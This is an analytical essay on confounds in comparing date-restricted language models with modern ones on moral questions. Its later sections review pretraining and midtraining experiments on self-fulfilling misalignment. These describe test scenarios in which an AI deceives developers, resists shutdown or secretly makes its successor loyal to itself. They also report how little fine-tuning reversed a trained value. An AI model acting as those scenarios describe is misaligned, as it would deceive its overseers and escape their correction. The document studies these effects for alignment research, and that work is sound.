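Even when every document in its corpus is correctly dated, a date-restricted model differs from every available modern model in more than its cutoff. Old text contains more transcription errors than web text and comes from fewer genres and a narrower group of writers. It also contains nothing by or about AI assistants. Any of these differences could lead a restricted model and a modern one to answer a moral question differently, for reasons that have little to do with the year.

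### Scanning errors and guessing

Software had to transcribe all of talkie's training text from paper. Levine and colleagues print a garbled passage from *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, in which stray symbols break up the words and "Munchkins" is missing its first letter. To measure how such errors affect performance, they trained models on different transcriptions of pre-1931 texts with the same amount of computation. Averaged over 63 tests, models trained on conventional machine transcriptions reached 30% of the performance of models trained on human ones. Cleaning the machine text with simple pattern-matching rules raised the figure to about 70%.

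These figures describe general ability, and it is unclear how much noise changes answers to moral questions. One way it could do so is by making a model guess more often. Suppose a question has two answers, and a model responds to the content of the question a fraction c of the time and picks at random otherwise. If v is the probability that it gives the modern answer when it responds to the content, the measured value is

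V = c · v + (1 − c) · ½

If a modern model and a restricted model both have v = 0.9, but c is 0.95 for the modern one and 0.5 for the restricted one, they score 0.88 and 0.70, which looks like a difference in values. Guessing can also make a real difference look smaller. If the restricted model has v = 0.1 instead, it scores 0.30, so the measured gap is 0.58 when the gap in v is 0.80.

A researcher can estimate c by asking questions in the same format about facts the model certainly learned. The model's accuracy on these questions is a = c + (1 − c)/2, so c = 2a − 1. The restricted model in the example would get 75% of them right, which gives c = 0.5, and solving the earlier formula for v then recovers 0.1. This correction assumes that the model guesses evenly between the options and finds moral questions no harder to follow than factual ones. The modern base models that Liu, Xu and colleagues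 tested almost always picked the first option, so a researcher would also have to ask each question with the options in both orders and average the results.

Better transcription would reduce the problem at its source. Levine and colleagues plan to retranscribe talkie's whole corpus with their own text-recognition system.

### Size and genre

Old corpora are small, so a view that few people put into print may appear too rarely for a model to learn it. TypewriterLM's corpus of 54 billion tokens includes a collection of pamphlets from the American Revolution, but Luo and colleagues count only about 80,000 tokens in the collection, roughly the length of a novel. If the model never expresses the pamphleteers' opinions, that is weak evidence about whether people held them. Training the modern model on a sample of the same size, with the same number of passes, would make the rare views in its corpus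 about as hard to learn.

Genre is harder to equalise. Harvard library books, which lean toward American publications, make up 97.7% of TypewriterLM's corpus. British Library books make up another 1.7%, parliamentary debates 0.36%, and the Old Bailey trials, the main record of ordinary people speaking, 0.07%. The web contains far more informal writing. If TypewriterLM disapproved of divorce and a web-trained model did not, the cause could be the century the text comes from or the difference between people who wrote library books and people who post in forums.

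There is some evidence that the choice of sources alone can change a model's opinions. In *Language models trained on media diets can predict public opinion*, Chu, Andreas and colleagues (2023) adapted language models to online news, television or radio. The texts came from the same period but differed in outlet and medium. They compared the models' answers with national surveys on COVID-19 and consumer confidence. The answers helped predict the opinions of people who followed the corresponding media, especially those who followed them closely. The study gave existing models further training, so the size of the effect may not carry over to pretraining from scratch.

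A few sources span both eras, so a comparison can keep the genre fixed. The collection of British parliamentary debates that Luo and colleagues used runs from 1802 to 2023, but the part up to 1913 contains only 193 million tokens. At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model of about ten million parameters. Court decisions offer more text. Harvard's Caselaw Access Project holds more than seven million decisions, going back to the founding of the United States, according to Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Data Trained This AI Model*. A pair of models trained on decisions from before and after 1931 would differ much less in genre than talkie and its twin, although they would mostly show how judges' views had changed.

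The same Harvard initiative plans to release about two million newspaper pages with the Boston Public Library. These pages would add variety to the old corpora, but a matching modern corpus would then need the same proportion of newspapers.

### Whose writing survives

The people whose books were published and kept by libraries were never a cross-section of the public. Underwood and colleagues acknowledge that a benchmark built on published writing mostly reflects the experience of elites. They deliberately included books by women, the autobiography of a formerly enslaved man, and English-language books from cities such as Bombay, Dublin and Tokyo in theirs. Polay and colleagues object that talkie's makers instead relied on easily available digital repositories, according to Digital Humanities Now's summary.

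The choice of author can matter a lot, as in the benchmark question about how central the British official Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India. The Indian nationalist historian Baman Das Basu wrote in 1922 that Indians had introduced it themselves and had founded the Hindu College long before Macaulay wrote his minute on education. The colonial government's education commission reported in 1882 that Macaulay's advocacy had been decisive. Both texts are old enough for talkie's corpus. A model's answer may depend on how many documents from each side it was trained on.

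A change in who gets published can look like a change in opinion. Suppose 80% of women and 40% of men supported some reform in both 1900 and 2020. If women made up 10% of authors in the old corpus and 45% in the modern one, support among authors would rise from 44% to 58%, entirely because the mix of authors changed. Unrepresentative authorship can also hide a real change, if the people who got into print adopted a view decades before everyone else.

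Researchers could label documents by the author's sex, occupation and country, then sample both corpora to the same proportions. They could also describe the author in the prompt, as Underwood and colleagues do. When they gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 descriptions from other questions, its scores fell by 6 to 14 points, so the model was using the descriptions. Neither method can recover the views of people who left almost no writing, and nobody seems to have measured how much this bias changes a restricted model's answers on moral questions.

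### No assistant to imitate

Modern web text contains chatbot transcripts and a lot of discussion of how AI systems behave. talkie's corpus contains neither, if its documents are dated correctly. It may include fiction about artificial servants, since Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot", appeared in English in 1923.

On the persona selection view, tuning picks out an assistant character that the model already learned in pretraining. With talkie, tuning would have to build one from clerks, butlers and encyclopedists. The historian Benjamin Breen's *Who does Talkie say it is?* collects answers that talkie gave to "Who are you?" while individual neurons were turned up or down. They include an Egyptian sin-cleanser, a water-hen and Rebellion personified. The collection is weighted towards strange replies, and Breen modelled it on a similar one for the modern model Qwen,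 so it doesn't establish that talkie's identity is less stable than a modern model's. But it shows some of the characters that talkie can produce in place of a chatbot.

A modern model may have learned from chatbot transcripts that an assistant avoids taking sides. After the same tuning, a restricted model might answer more bluntly because its corpus had no such transcripts, even if that corpus was no more one-sided on the issue than the modern model's. Researchers could then mistake its bluntness for evidence of old-fashioned values. The size of this effect is unknown.

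Comparing base models removes the effect of tuning a model to play an assistant character. Kocur used only base models as modern comparators because a tuned one would have mixed the effects of alignment training with those of the period. A base model can still continue a prompt in the voice of a chatbot, but this is less likely when the question is about what a neighbour or a character in a story should do than when it is put to "you". A modern corpus that ends before ChatGPT would exclude most chatbot transcripts while keeping modern moral debate.

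### What the modern twin controls

talkie's twin has the same architecture and used the same amount of computation. The computation needed for pretraining is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, or about 2 × 10²² operations for talkie. With the same number of parameters, equal computation therefore also means about the same number of tokens. The twin rules out explanations based on the size or design of the network, which a comparison with GPT-5.5 can't do.

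Comparing talkie with its twin does not control for ability, because a model learns less from noisy text than from clean text. Levine and colleagues found that talkie did worse than its twin on standard tests on average, though the two performed similarly on language understanding and numeracy. The twin was well ahead on knowledge, but removing questions that would have been anachronistic in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The researchers suspect that transcription errors and the different mix of subjects explain much of the rest.

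The ranking reverses on tests built from old texts. Underwood and colleagues tested both base models on questions based on writing from 1831 to 1930 and counted how often each assigned the highest probability to the correct answer.

| Questions from 1831–1930 | talkie | Modern twin |
|---|---|---|
| Filling in missing text | 39.5% | 18.2% |
| Writing for a specified context | 24.9% | 13.6% |
| Knowledge and inference | 44.0% | 34.1% |

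Each model therefore looks more knowledgeable on questions from its own period. A questionnaire about values could favour one model in the same way. If its items assume modern institutions, part of the gap between the models may come from talkie's failure to understand those items. Removing them would be a sensible first step.

Comparison with the twin also can't separate the effect of date from the effects of transcription quality, genre, authorship or material about AI. With a single run of each model, chance could account for some of the gap too.

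Matching the models on ability would remove one of these complications. Levine and colleagues trained pairs of old and modern models with several amounts of computation, so a researcher could compare talkie with a modern model that was trained with less computation and does equally well on questions suited to both periods. If the difference in values disappeared, ability would be the likely cause. Otherwise, the researcher could examine genre and authorship next.

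### Questions in the wrong century's prose

A model can also do badly because of the way a question is written. Luo and colleagues tested this with HellaSwag, a benchmark in which a model reads the start of an everyday scene and picks the most plausible of four endings. They removed examples that depended on knowledge or culture from after 1800, which left 5,362 on topics such as cooking, fishing and family life. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite examples in older prose, which produced 2,048 new versions. Baking cookies, for example, might become baking biscuits at the hearth.

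| Model | Timeless topics, modern prose | Timeless topics, older prose |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL (modern) | 48.2% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3-4B (modern) | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| GPT-1900 | 32.3% | 36.0% |
| TypewriterLM | 36.2% | 40.0% |
| talkie | 51.2% | 52.3% |

Filtering the topics had hardly changed the scores. Rewriting the questions in older prose lowered the scores of both modern models and raised those of GPT-1900 and TypewriterLM, while talkie's small gain was not statistically significant. The rewritten set is smaller and may be easier or harder overall, but that alone wouldn't move old and modern models in opposite directions. GPT-2 XL led TypewriterLM by 12 points on questions in modern prose but by only 1.2 on those in older prose, so nearly all of its advantage depended on the style of the questions.

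Many tests of values compare the probabilities a model gives to two written answers, and those probabilities also depend on wording. If the tolerant answer sounds modern and the intolerant one sounds Victorian, a model trained on old text may give the second a higher probability because of its style. In data from Yakura and colleagues, talkie's base model had an average loss of 2.6 per token on a participant's answer that spanking is "not a good practice", although talkie's own verdict was that spanking is justifiable. Another participant's answer opposed interracial marriage, as talkie's did, but in an ungrammatical phrase about tainted bloodlines, and the loss was 7.3. The two answers followed different prompts, so the numbers are only an illustration, but the loss clearly doesn't measure agreement.

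Training on old text can change how a model handles style without adding much knowledge. Underwood and colleagues found that fine-tuning a small Qwen model on period text raised its accuracy at filling in missing passages from 8.6% to 36.2%, while its score on knowledge and inference fell slightly. *How Surprising Is Historical Italian to Language Models?* (2026) similarly reports that modern models had difficulty predicting historical Italian but still represented its meaning well.

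Researchers can reduce this problem by writing every question and both of its answers in each style and giving all versions to both models. If the gap between the models appears in both styles, wording is an unlikely explanation. Limiting the models' answers to one-word verdicts also leaves less room for style. People need to check the rewritten versions, because a modern model asked for Victorian prose may also add Victorian opinions.

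### When the question itself changes

Some questions mean different things to the two models, however carefully they are worded. In 1900, "intercourse" usually meant conversation or dealings between people, so an old model's approval of intercourse between unmarried men and women might refer to socialising, not sex. Luo and colleagues tested TypewriterLM on words whose meanings shifted during industrialisation and found that it could produce both the older and the newer senses. Researchers therefore can't assume that a model uses a word only in its old sense, even if its training data stops in 1913.

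Words can also gain or lose moral approval. *Text-based inference of moral sentiment change* (Xie, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues, 2020) traced attitudes to slavery and democracy over centuries using word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers based on the words that appear near them. If a question contains such a morally charged word, the model may react to the word rather than to the practice the question describes. Asking about voting rights without using "democracy" helps to separate the model's reaction to the practice from its reaction to the word.

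Concepts that didn't exist when the corpus was written need replacing or removing. Yakura and colleagues considered a 1954 poll question about a Supreme Court decision that no model with a 1930 cutoff could know about. They could recast it as a question about teaching children of different races in the same schools. They reworded a question on "the birth control movement" for the opposite reason, because people today might not recognise the movement. The new version asked about married couples limiting the number of their children. Other items failed because they didn't produce a judgment. For example, when a sentence began with the amount a government spends on poor relief, talkie completed it with a word such as "large".

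Even a question that is well understood may measure a different attitude in older text. One item on the Symbolic Racism 2000 Scale, a questionnaire developed for Americans, suggests that Black people could be as well off as white people if they tried harder. Agreement counts as racist because it blames inequality on a lack of effort. A writer in 1900 who thought Black people were innately inferior might disagree, believing that no effort could close the gap, and would then be scored as less racist than someone who agreed, despite holding a more racist belief.

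Such questionnaires have problems even with modern models. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models this scale and two others, one on sexism and one on morality. Small rephrasings changed most models' answers no more than they changed people's. But when the researchers reversed the order of the answer options, Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism scale.

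They also compared the questionnaire scores with what the models did in practical tasks. For sexism, they looked at gendered language in reference letters, and for racism, at whether the models recommended better-off neighbourhoods to white users than to Black users. In both tasks, models with lower scores tended to show more bias. Yet models that scored high on sexism also tended to score high on racism, much as people do. A coherent pattern of answers is therefore weak evidence that a questionnaire works.

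Jung and colleagues suggest that direct questions about sensitive topics may trigger safety training that a request for a reference letter does not. If so, a tuned modern model could look much less prejudiced than a restricted model on a questionnaire but hardly differ from it in practice. Nearly all of their models had been tuned, so the results don't show whether base models have the same problem. A better test of restricted models would combine direct questions with tasks that made sense in both periods, such as writing a character reference for a clerk or a housemaid.

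### Changing one difference at a time

A team could also add scanning errors to the modern corpus by printing the text in old typefaces, adding the blur and stains of old scans, and running it through the same recognition software and cleaning rules as the historical text. This would be more realistic than swapping letters at random, because real errors cluster around columns, headings and damaged paper.

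Suppose M is the ordinary modern corpus, M₁ is a modern corpus with its genres matched to the old one, and M₂ is M₁ with scanning errors added. If R is the old corpus, the total difference splits into steps:

V(M) − V(R) = [V(M) − V(M₁)] + [V(M₁) − V(M₂)] + [V(M₂) − V(R)]

As an invented example, if M is 0.70, M₁ is 0.60, M₂ is 0.55 and R is 0.10, genre accounts for 0.10 of the difference between M and R, and scanning errors account for 0.05. The remaining 0.45 could come from the date, but also from authorship, AI-related text or style. Adding the errors before matching the genres might change how the 0.15 is divided between them, but the 0.45 would stay the same. Each step requires another pretraining run, so it makes sense to start with small models.

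### Several cutoffs in one pipeline

Another remedy is to train several models in the same way but with different cutoffs, and look for the cutoff at which an answer changes. Differences in software or architecture can't explain a change between neighbouring models. The comparison works only if the other properties of the corpus stay steady from one cutoff to the next.

*Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describes two series of yearly models, ChronoBERT and ChronoGPT, which were first trained on 7 billion tokens from before 2000 and then on another 65 billion tokens of later text. Starting with the 2013 models, the training data included text from Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, and prediction loss dropped significantly. If a moral stance had also shifted that year, it would be unclear whether newer text or a new kind of text caused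 it. Each later model has also had more training than the one before it.

A control model would help with both problems. A team could continue training the 2012 model on as much additional text as the 2013 model received, but all from before 2013, including older web pages. If a stance changed in both models, the text from 2013 would not be the cause. The team should also keep the mix of sources constant, though the limited supply of early text makes this difficult.

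Researchers also need to check that each cutoff had its intended effect on the model. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) gives models the words "In [year] there" and measures the probability of past, present and future verbs. Across 13 modern models, the current year estimated this way was within 0.85 years of the true cutoff on average, compared with 2.71 years for estimates based on how well the models predicted dated text. A series of models whose estimated current year did not advance with the cutoff would be poorly suited to studying values.

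### Known changes and expected constants

If yearly models reflect the opinions in their text, their answers should shift in line with changes that surveys have documented. The shift need not be as large as the one in the surveys, because each year's corpus also contains the text from earlier years. Suppose each year from 2000 to 2024 adds the same amount of text and support for some policy rises steadily from 40% to 70%. Average support across the whole corpus is 55% in 2024, so it has risen by half as much as actual support. Continued training, in which the model sees the latest text last, might bring the model closer to 70%.

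The timing of the change is therefore more informative than its size. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) compares models' portrayals of 36 countries with successive rounds of the World Values Survey. It shuffles the order of each model's changes between rounds, which preserves their overall direction but not their timing, and tests whether the real order fits the survey better. The models' portrayals usually changed in the right general direction, though none captured the full amount of change.

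Those were modern models answering about different dates, but a series of yearly models could take the same test. If their answers changed when public attitudes did across many questions, text quality or genre would be hard to credit for the match, unless those changed on the same schedule. A match would also show what separate cutoffs add over prompting a single modern model, which is a poor substitute. The six models in *ChronoCulture* (2026) predicted nearly the same attitudes for different years, and naming the year did not reliably help. For periods before opinion polls, the embedding method of Xie and colleagues could estimate how attitudes changed, although it would inherit the biases of the same printed record.

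Questions on which no difference is expected serve the opposite purpose. If talkie and its twin disagree about whether to keep a promise at some cost to oneself, and dated texts suggest that opinion on this has not changed, the gap gives an estimate of what noise, genre and wording contribute. A researcher can subtract it, working in log-odds so that answers near 0 or 1 are not compressed:

era effect = gap on the contested question − gap on the control question

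If the gap is 3.0 on a question about divorce and 0.8 on the control question, subtracting the second from the first leaves 2.2. The subtraction assumes that the other differences affect both questions equally, so they should have the same format and be equally hard to follow. Theft is a poor topic for the control because nearly everyone condemns it and a small change in wording can move the log-odds a lot. Several controls are better than one. If their gaps range from −1 to 2, for example, the remaining 2.2 on divorce is much less convincing.

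## Removing one subject from the corpus

A date cutoff changes a corpus's spelling, genres and authorship along with its period. Removing one subject from modern web text avoids most of these changes because the rest of the corpus stays the same. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) came close to a clean version of this experiment in *Alignment Pretraining*, where they tested whether pretraining text about AI affects what a model does when it is told that it is an AI. If many documents describe AI systems that deceive people or resist being switched off, a model might learn to expect AIs to behave this way and then do so itself. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment, where misalignment means acting against the intentions of the people responsible for the system.

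### Four models and 4,174 dilemmas

The experiment compared four 6.9-billion-parameter models, pretrained on 500 billion tokens of web text and midtrained on another 50 billion. The unfiltered model learned from the web's existing text about AI. For the filtered model, a program removed every document that contained a term such as "HAL 9000", "OpenAI" or "LLM". It also removed documents that combined a word for an intelligent machine, such as "robot", with a negative word such as "kills" or "dangerous". This filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data and 7.9% of the midtraining data. Repeats of other documents from the same corpus replaced the removed text.

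The other two models were trained on the unfiltered corpus plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of their tokens. Each document was an invented news article, lecture, film plot or similar text about an AI facing a high-stakes decision. The AI chose the misaligned action in one model's documents and the aligned action in the other's.

To measure the effect, Tice and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions based on writing about AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can either make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. The 2,671 questions based on articles and podcasts each had about 2,800 matching synthetic documents of each kind. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook and had no matching documents. The researchers asked every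 question in eight formats, with the options in both orders, and recorded how often a model chose the misaligned action.

| Model | Article questions, untuned | Article questions, tuned | Textbook questions, untuned | Textbook questions, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 41% | 40% | 39% |
| Filtered | 31% | 31% | 22% | 26% |
| With misaligned-AI text | 51% | 27% | 40% | 19% |
| With aligned-AI text | 9% | 12% | 6% | 10% |

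The tuned models in the table received the instruction "You are an AI assistant." With an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, their rates on the article questions were 34%, 28%, 21% and 9%.

### What the text about AI did before tuning

Removing talk of AI lowered the untuned model's rate by 14 points on the article questions and 18 on the textbook questions. Adding stories of misaligned AI raised the rate by 6 points on the questions the stories matched and hardly changed it on the others. Adding stories of well-behaved AI lowered the rate by 36 points on the article questions and 34 on the textbook questions.

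The drop on the textbook questions suggests the model did more than memorise answers, although a single model wrote both sets of questions, in the same format and on similar topics. Tice and colleagues also tried other kinds of positive text during midtraining, such as *Huckleberry Finn* rewritten with a cheerful AI companion. These stories worked much less well than the matched documents. The large effect of the aligned-AI text may therefore depend on how closely it resembled the test.

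The filtered model still chose the misaligned action 31% of the time, but this doesn't establish that models can learn to make such choices without text about AI, because the filtered model may have been guessing on many questions. With two options, a model that guessed on 62% of the questions and chose the aligned action on the rest would also score 31%. On a separate personality test, the filtered model's answers were closer to chance than the unfiltered model's. Tice and colleagues think this is because the filtered model had learned little about how an AI should behave.

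Guessing could also have inflated the unfiltered model's misalignment rate. Its answers depended more on the order of the options than the other models' did, and an answer that depends only on order counts as misaligned half the time. For most prompts, the base models chose the first option between 40% and 60% of the time. Suppose the unfiltered model chose it 60% of the time because, in a fifth of its answers, it picked the first option regardless of content. If it otherwise behaved like the filtered model, its misalignment rate would be 35%, so order bias of this size would explain about 4 of the 14 points between the two models.

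### The same tuning, different effects

All four models then received the same supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations, followed by DPO on more than 250,000 pairs of answers. The gap between the unfiltered and filtered models shrank from 14 points to between 4 and 10, depending on the instruction. The gap between the unfiltered model and the one trained with aligned-AI text remained large.

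These results bear on Evan Hubinger's argument that post-training swamps whatever the corpus contributed. Before tuning, filtering out discussion of AI shifted the odds of the misaligned action by about 0.9 bits, and adding aligned-AI text shifted them by 3, so Hubinger's guess of a couple of bits for text about AI risk was reasonable. But tuning shifted the unfiltered model's odds by only 0.2 bits, too little to outweigh either effect. This is not an entirely fair test of his argument, because the safety examples in the tuning data were mostly about dangerous requests and toxic language and hardly touched on deception or the pursuit of power, which the questions tested.

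The results for the model with extra misaligned-AI text are harder to explain. Before tuning, this model chose the misaligned action more often than the other three. After tuning, it did so less often than both the unfiltered and filtered models, under all four instructions tested and on both sets of questions.

If tuning and corpus simply added up in log-odds, tuning would have changed the log-odds of the misaligned action by the same amount in every model. The article questions, with the "AI assistant" instruction, give these changes instead:

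| Model | Change in log-odds from tuning |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | −0.15 |
| Filtered | +0.02 |
| With misaligned-AI text | −1.04 |
| With aligned-AI text | +0.33 |

If the model with misaligned-AI text had changed by −0.15, as the unfiltered model did, it would have ended at 47%, but it ended at 27%. In the two-by-two design, this is a large interaction, and it reverses the sign of the corpus effect. Anyone who measured only the tuned models would conclude that stories about misaligned AI make a model safer, while the untuned models suggest the opposite.

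The additive formula assumes that the reward applies directly to the answers being tested. Here the tuning data contained few choices like those in the questions, so the models had to generalise from other examples. Tuning a model to refuse dangerous requests may also make it less likely to deceive a developer, depending on what it already associates with each. A model that has read thousands of accounts of AI misconduct might group different kinds of misconduct together, so that tuning against one weakens the others.

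### Why toxic text might help

An experiment on toxic language provides some evidence for this kind of mechanism. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with about a billion parameters on C4, a cleaned collection of web pages, and posts from 4chan, an online forum known for abuse. They kept the amount of clean text constant and increased the share of 4chan text from 0% to 25% in steps of 5 percentage points, training two models at each step.

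Their hypothesis concerns how a network stores concepts. A network has to represent more features than it has dimensions, so the directions that stand for different features overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of a feature i as

E(i) = max over j ≠ i of | vᵢ · vⱼ |

where v is a feature's direction, scaled to length one. An entanglement near 1 means that the direction almost coincides with that of some other feature, or with its opposite, so changing one also changes the other. In a tiny network with 12 features and only four dimensions, a feature that was rare in the training data was highly entangled. Its entanglement fell as the researchers added more examples of it.

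The larger models showed a similar pattern. Base models trained with more 4chan text produced more toxic language but also became better at recognising it. Simple classifiers reading the activations of individual attention heads, which are components of the network's layers, separated toxic from harmless text more accurately in the model trained with 25% 4chan text than in the one trained with none.

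Li and colleagues then tried to suppress the toxicity by shifting the activations of 30 attention heads while the model wrote. Up to a point, adding 4chan text to the corpus made this steering more effective, and models trained with it were less toxic after steering than models trained only on clean text. The researchers describe a 25% share of 4chan text as deliberately excessive.

The corpus effect again reverses between the untreated and treated models. However, unlike fine-tuning, steering leaves the weights unchanged and uses the toxicity direction itself, so a cleaner direction almost necessarily helps it. Fine-tuning might benefit in the same way, as Tice and colleagues suggest it did in their experiment, but the steering results do not establish this.

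### Early text and late text

The timing of the added text also mattered. Tice and colleagues trained some versions on the synthetic documents only during midtraining, and others only in a final billion tokens of training, half of which were synthetic. The table shows how often the models chose misaligned answers to the article questions. The tuned models were given the same instruction as before.

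| When the model met the documents | Misaligned-AI text, untuned | Misaligned-AI text, tuned | Aligned-AI text, untuned | Aligned-AI text, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 51% | 27% | 9% | 12% |
| Midtraining only | 67% | 47% | 6% | 20% |
| Final billion tokens only | 74% | 48% | 1% | 14% |

Late documents had the larger effect before tuning, even though there were only about a tenth as many of them. With misaligned-AI text, the models trained on it only late also stayed worse than the unfiltered model after tuning. The surprising improvement appeared only in the model trained on such text throughout.

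Early exposure may give a model time to build a distinct concept of misaligned AI, which tuning can then target. But the result may instead reflect other differences between the models. Tice and colleagues made the unfiltered model by midtraining a pretrained checkpoint from an earlier project, and the versions with late documents start from that same checkpoint. The model with misaligned-AI text throughout comes from a new run with its data in a different order. So the amount of text, its timing and the pretraining run all differ between the model that improved and the versions that didn't.

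The improved model's rate also fell sharply early in midtraining, before any tuning, although the share of misaligned documents stayed the same. The researchers have no clear explanation for this. Pretraining a second unfiltered model with the same data order as the others would test whether the reversal depends on the old checkpoint.

### Other weaknesses of the comparison

Each condition had only one pretraining run, because a run took about 20,000 hours of processor time and cost roughly $35,000. The published error bars show variation across the eight question formats, not variation between repeated training runs. A 36-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the 6-point rise from misaligned-AI text could be.

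The filter also removed text that wasn't about AI. Its word list included "transformer", which can mean a type of neural network or a piece of electrical equipment. It also counted "goals" as a negative word when it appeared alongside a word for an intelligent machine. One removed document was a podcast transcript that was mostly an advertisement for a course on professional networking. Many others were about science, software, ecology or the military. The filtered model could therefore differ from the unfiltered one because it was trained on less text about these subjects, or because it was trained on some documents twice.

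It is also unclear how much text about AI remained in the corpus. Tice and colleagues designed the list to catch all 230 documents about misaligned AI in a sample they had labelled, so its success on that sample is weak evidence of how well it worked on documents they had not seen.

The questions measure which of two written options a model picks in a single exchange. They do identify obvious misconduct, since GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned option less than 1% of the time when asked to be helpful and harmless, and 99% of the time when asked to answer as a misaligned AI would. But a model that can recognise the right option may still do something else when it has tools and a long task. The pretraining also gave no protection against a known way of corrupting models. When the researchers fine-tuned the four models on harmful medical, financial or sports advice, all of them began giving harmful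 answers on unrelated subjects.

### Later tests with reinforcement learning

Commercial assistants go through much heavier post-training than these four models did, including reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested the same synthetic documents with this kind of post-training. The team trained one copy of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models, on 340 million tokens of aligned-AI documents and another copy on misaligned-AI documents. A third copy received neither. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, with no safety training.

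The three models still ranked in the expected order on Tice and colleagues' questions, but the gaps were smaller. The model trained on aligned documents and the one trained on misaligned documents scored about the same on five of seven tests of chat behaviour, including deception and blackmail. On a sixth, the model trained on misaligned documents behaved better. The models' average scores on tests where they acted as agents did not differ significantly.

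On the chat tests, the model was at least as well aligned with either kind of document as with neither. The OpenAI team suggests that training on stories about alignment failures, however they end, may make the subject more salient to a model and help it learn good behaviour later. This could also explain why text about misaligned AI throughout pretraining ended up helping in the original experiment. But the OpenAI experiment added documents only after pretraining, so it doesn't test whether an effect of the pretraining corpus would survive reinforcement learning.

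Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, looked for the point at which alignment midtraining fails. They invented a world in which an AI assigns ships' crews to trading runs. Some documents described dispatchers who followed a charter of fair rules, and others described dispatchers who maximised profit. After midtraining a model on 190 million tokens of charter documents, they fine-tuned it on 8,192 decisions in which the charter and profit favoured the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of those decisions with ones that favoured profit lowered the figure to 13%, although the model still endorsed the charter when asked about it.

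The effect also depended on the type of tuning. In another model, charter documents raised charter-following by 34 percentage points over a control after supervised fine-tuning, but by only 8 after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. Most of these results come from a single run per condition. They also concern an invented rulebook, which has far less support in the pretraining corpus than ordinary ideas about honesty or kindness.

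Values taught through a small number of documents can fade during later training, even if that training doesn't contradict them. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on about 3,000 documents that associated AI with compassion for animals. The model scored 77% on a test of moral reasoning about animals, compared with 40% for a model trained on question-and-answer pairs. This advantage disappeared after instruction tuning on 5,000 unrelated examples.

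Not every study found such fading. Baines and colleagues cite work at Anthropic in which documents about the company's written principles for its models improved the models' behaviour, and the improvement persisted through reinforcement learning. Geodesic Research, the non-profit group behind *Alignment Pretraining*, now says that reinforcement learning on long tasks may be the most critical source of misalignment, and wants to find starting points that withstand this training.

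Whether a value persists therefore seems to depend on how much text supports it, when that text appears in training, and whether later training works against it. To test the effect of the pretraining corpus directly, researchers could put the filtered and unfiltered models through the same reinforcement learning and repeat the questions at intervals.

### How completely a filter can remove a subject

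The checkpoint used for the unfiltered model comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which filtered text related to biological weapons out of a pretraining corpus. The full filter has two steps. A word search finds documents with at least two suspicious terms, then a small language model, trained as a classifier on labelled examples, selects which of those to remove. The word search alone removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents. In the midtraining data, it removed 9.4%, but adding the classifier reduced this to 5.0% by restoring harmless documents. The classifier used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the main language model, so a similar step could probably have kept the podcast advertisement from being removed.

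The filtered models did poorly on questions about dangerous biology and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of text about the removed subject. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after pretraining. However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information when the prompt contained it.

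Values may be much easier to put back than knowledge. A model needs many facts to answer questions about virology, and fine-tuning has to supply each of them. To choose between profit and fairness, a model only has to understand both options and prefer one, and 164 examples were enough to reverse that preference in the dispatcher experiment. The prompt can also supply missing knowledge. If a question explains that an AI could copy itself to another server, a filtered model has most of the information it needs to choose. Resistance to relearning biology is therefore weak evidence that removing a subject would permanently remove a related value.

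### Restriction by licence

Developers can also restrict a corpus by legal status. Common Pile, for example, is a collection of openly licensed and public domain text. Developers built such corpora mainly in response to copyright disputes, but researchers could use models trained on them to test where values come from.

Comparing a model trained on freely licensed text with a web-trained model would mostly test a change of sources, because a licence does not pick out a subject or a viewpoint. Government documents, scientific papers, software and old books are often free to use, while most journalism, recent fiction and personal writing are not. If the first model had less settled views on family life, the shortage of personal writing would be an obvious explanation.

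talkie, whose cutoff follows American copyright law, is partly a case of restriction by licence, so its moral verdicts come from a corpus limited by both age and legal status. Training a model on recent public-domain text, such as laws and official reports, alongside one trained on similar documents from before 1931 would help separate the two.

### Subject filter or date cutoff

A date cutoff can also remove talk of AI without relying on a list of words, but it leaves different text in the corpus than filtering by keyword does.

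| Restriction | Text about AI that remains | Other changes to the corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Cutoff at the end of 1930 | Stories about artificial beings, such as *R.U.R.* | Language, genre, authorship, scanning errors and a century of events |
| Cutoff in 2021 | HAL 9000, Skynet and decades of writing about AI risk | Recent events and recent web text |
| Subject filter on current text | Discussion that avoids the listed words | Loss of unrelated documents that happen to match |

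A word filter can also miss chatbot-written text that doesn't mention AI, such as a recipe or a travel guide, which may still carry an assistant's tone. A date cutoff before ChatGPT excludes nearly all such text. But the filtered model in the experiment by Tice and colleagues kept modern vocabulary and modern moral debate, which talkie lacks.

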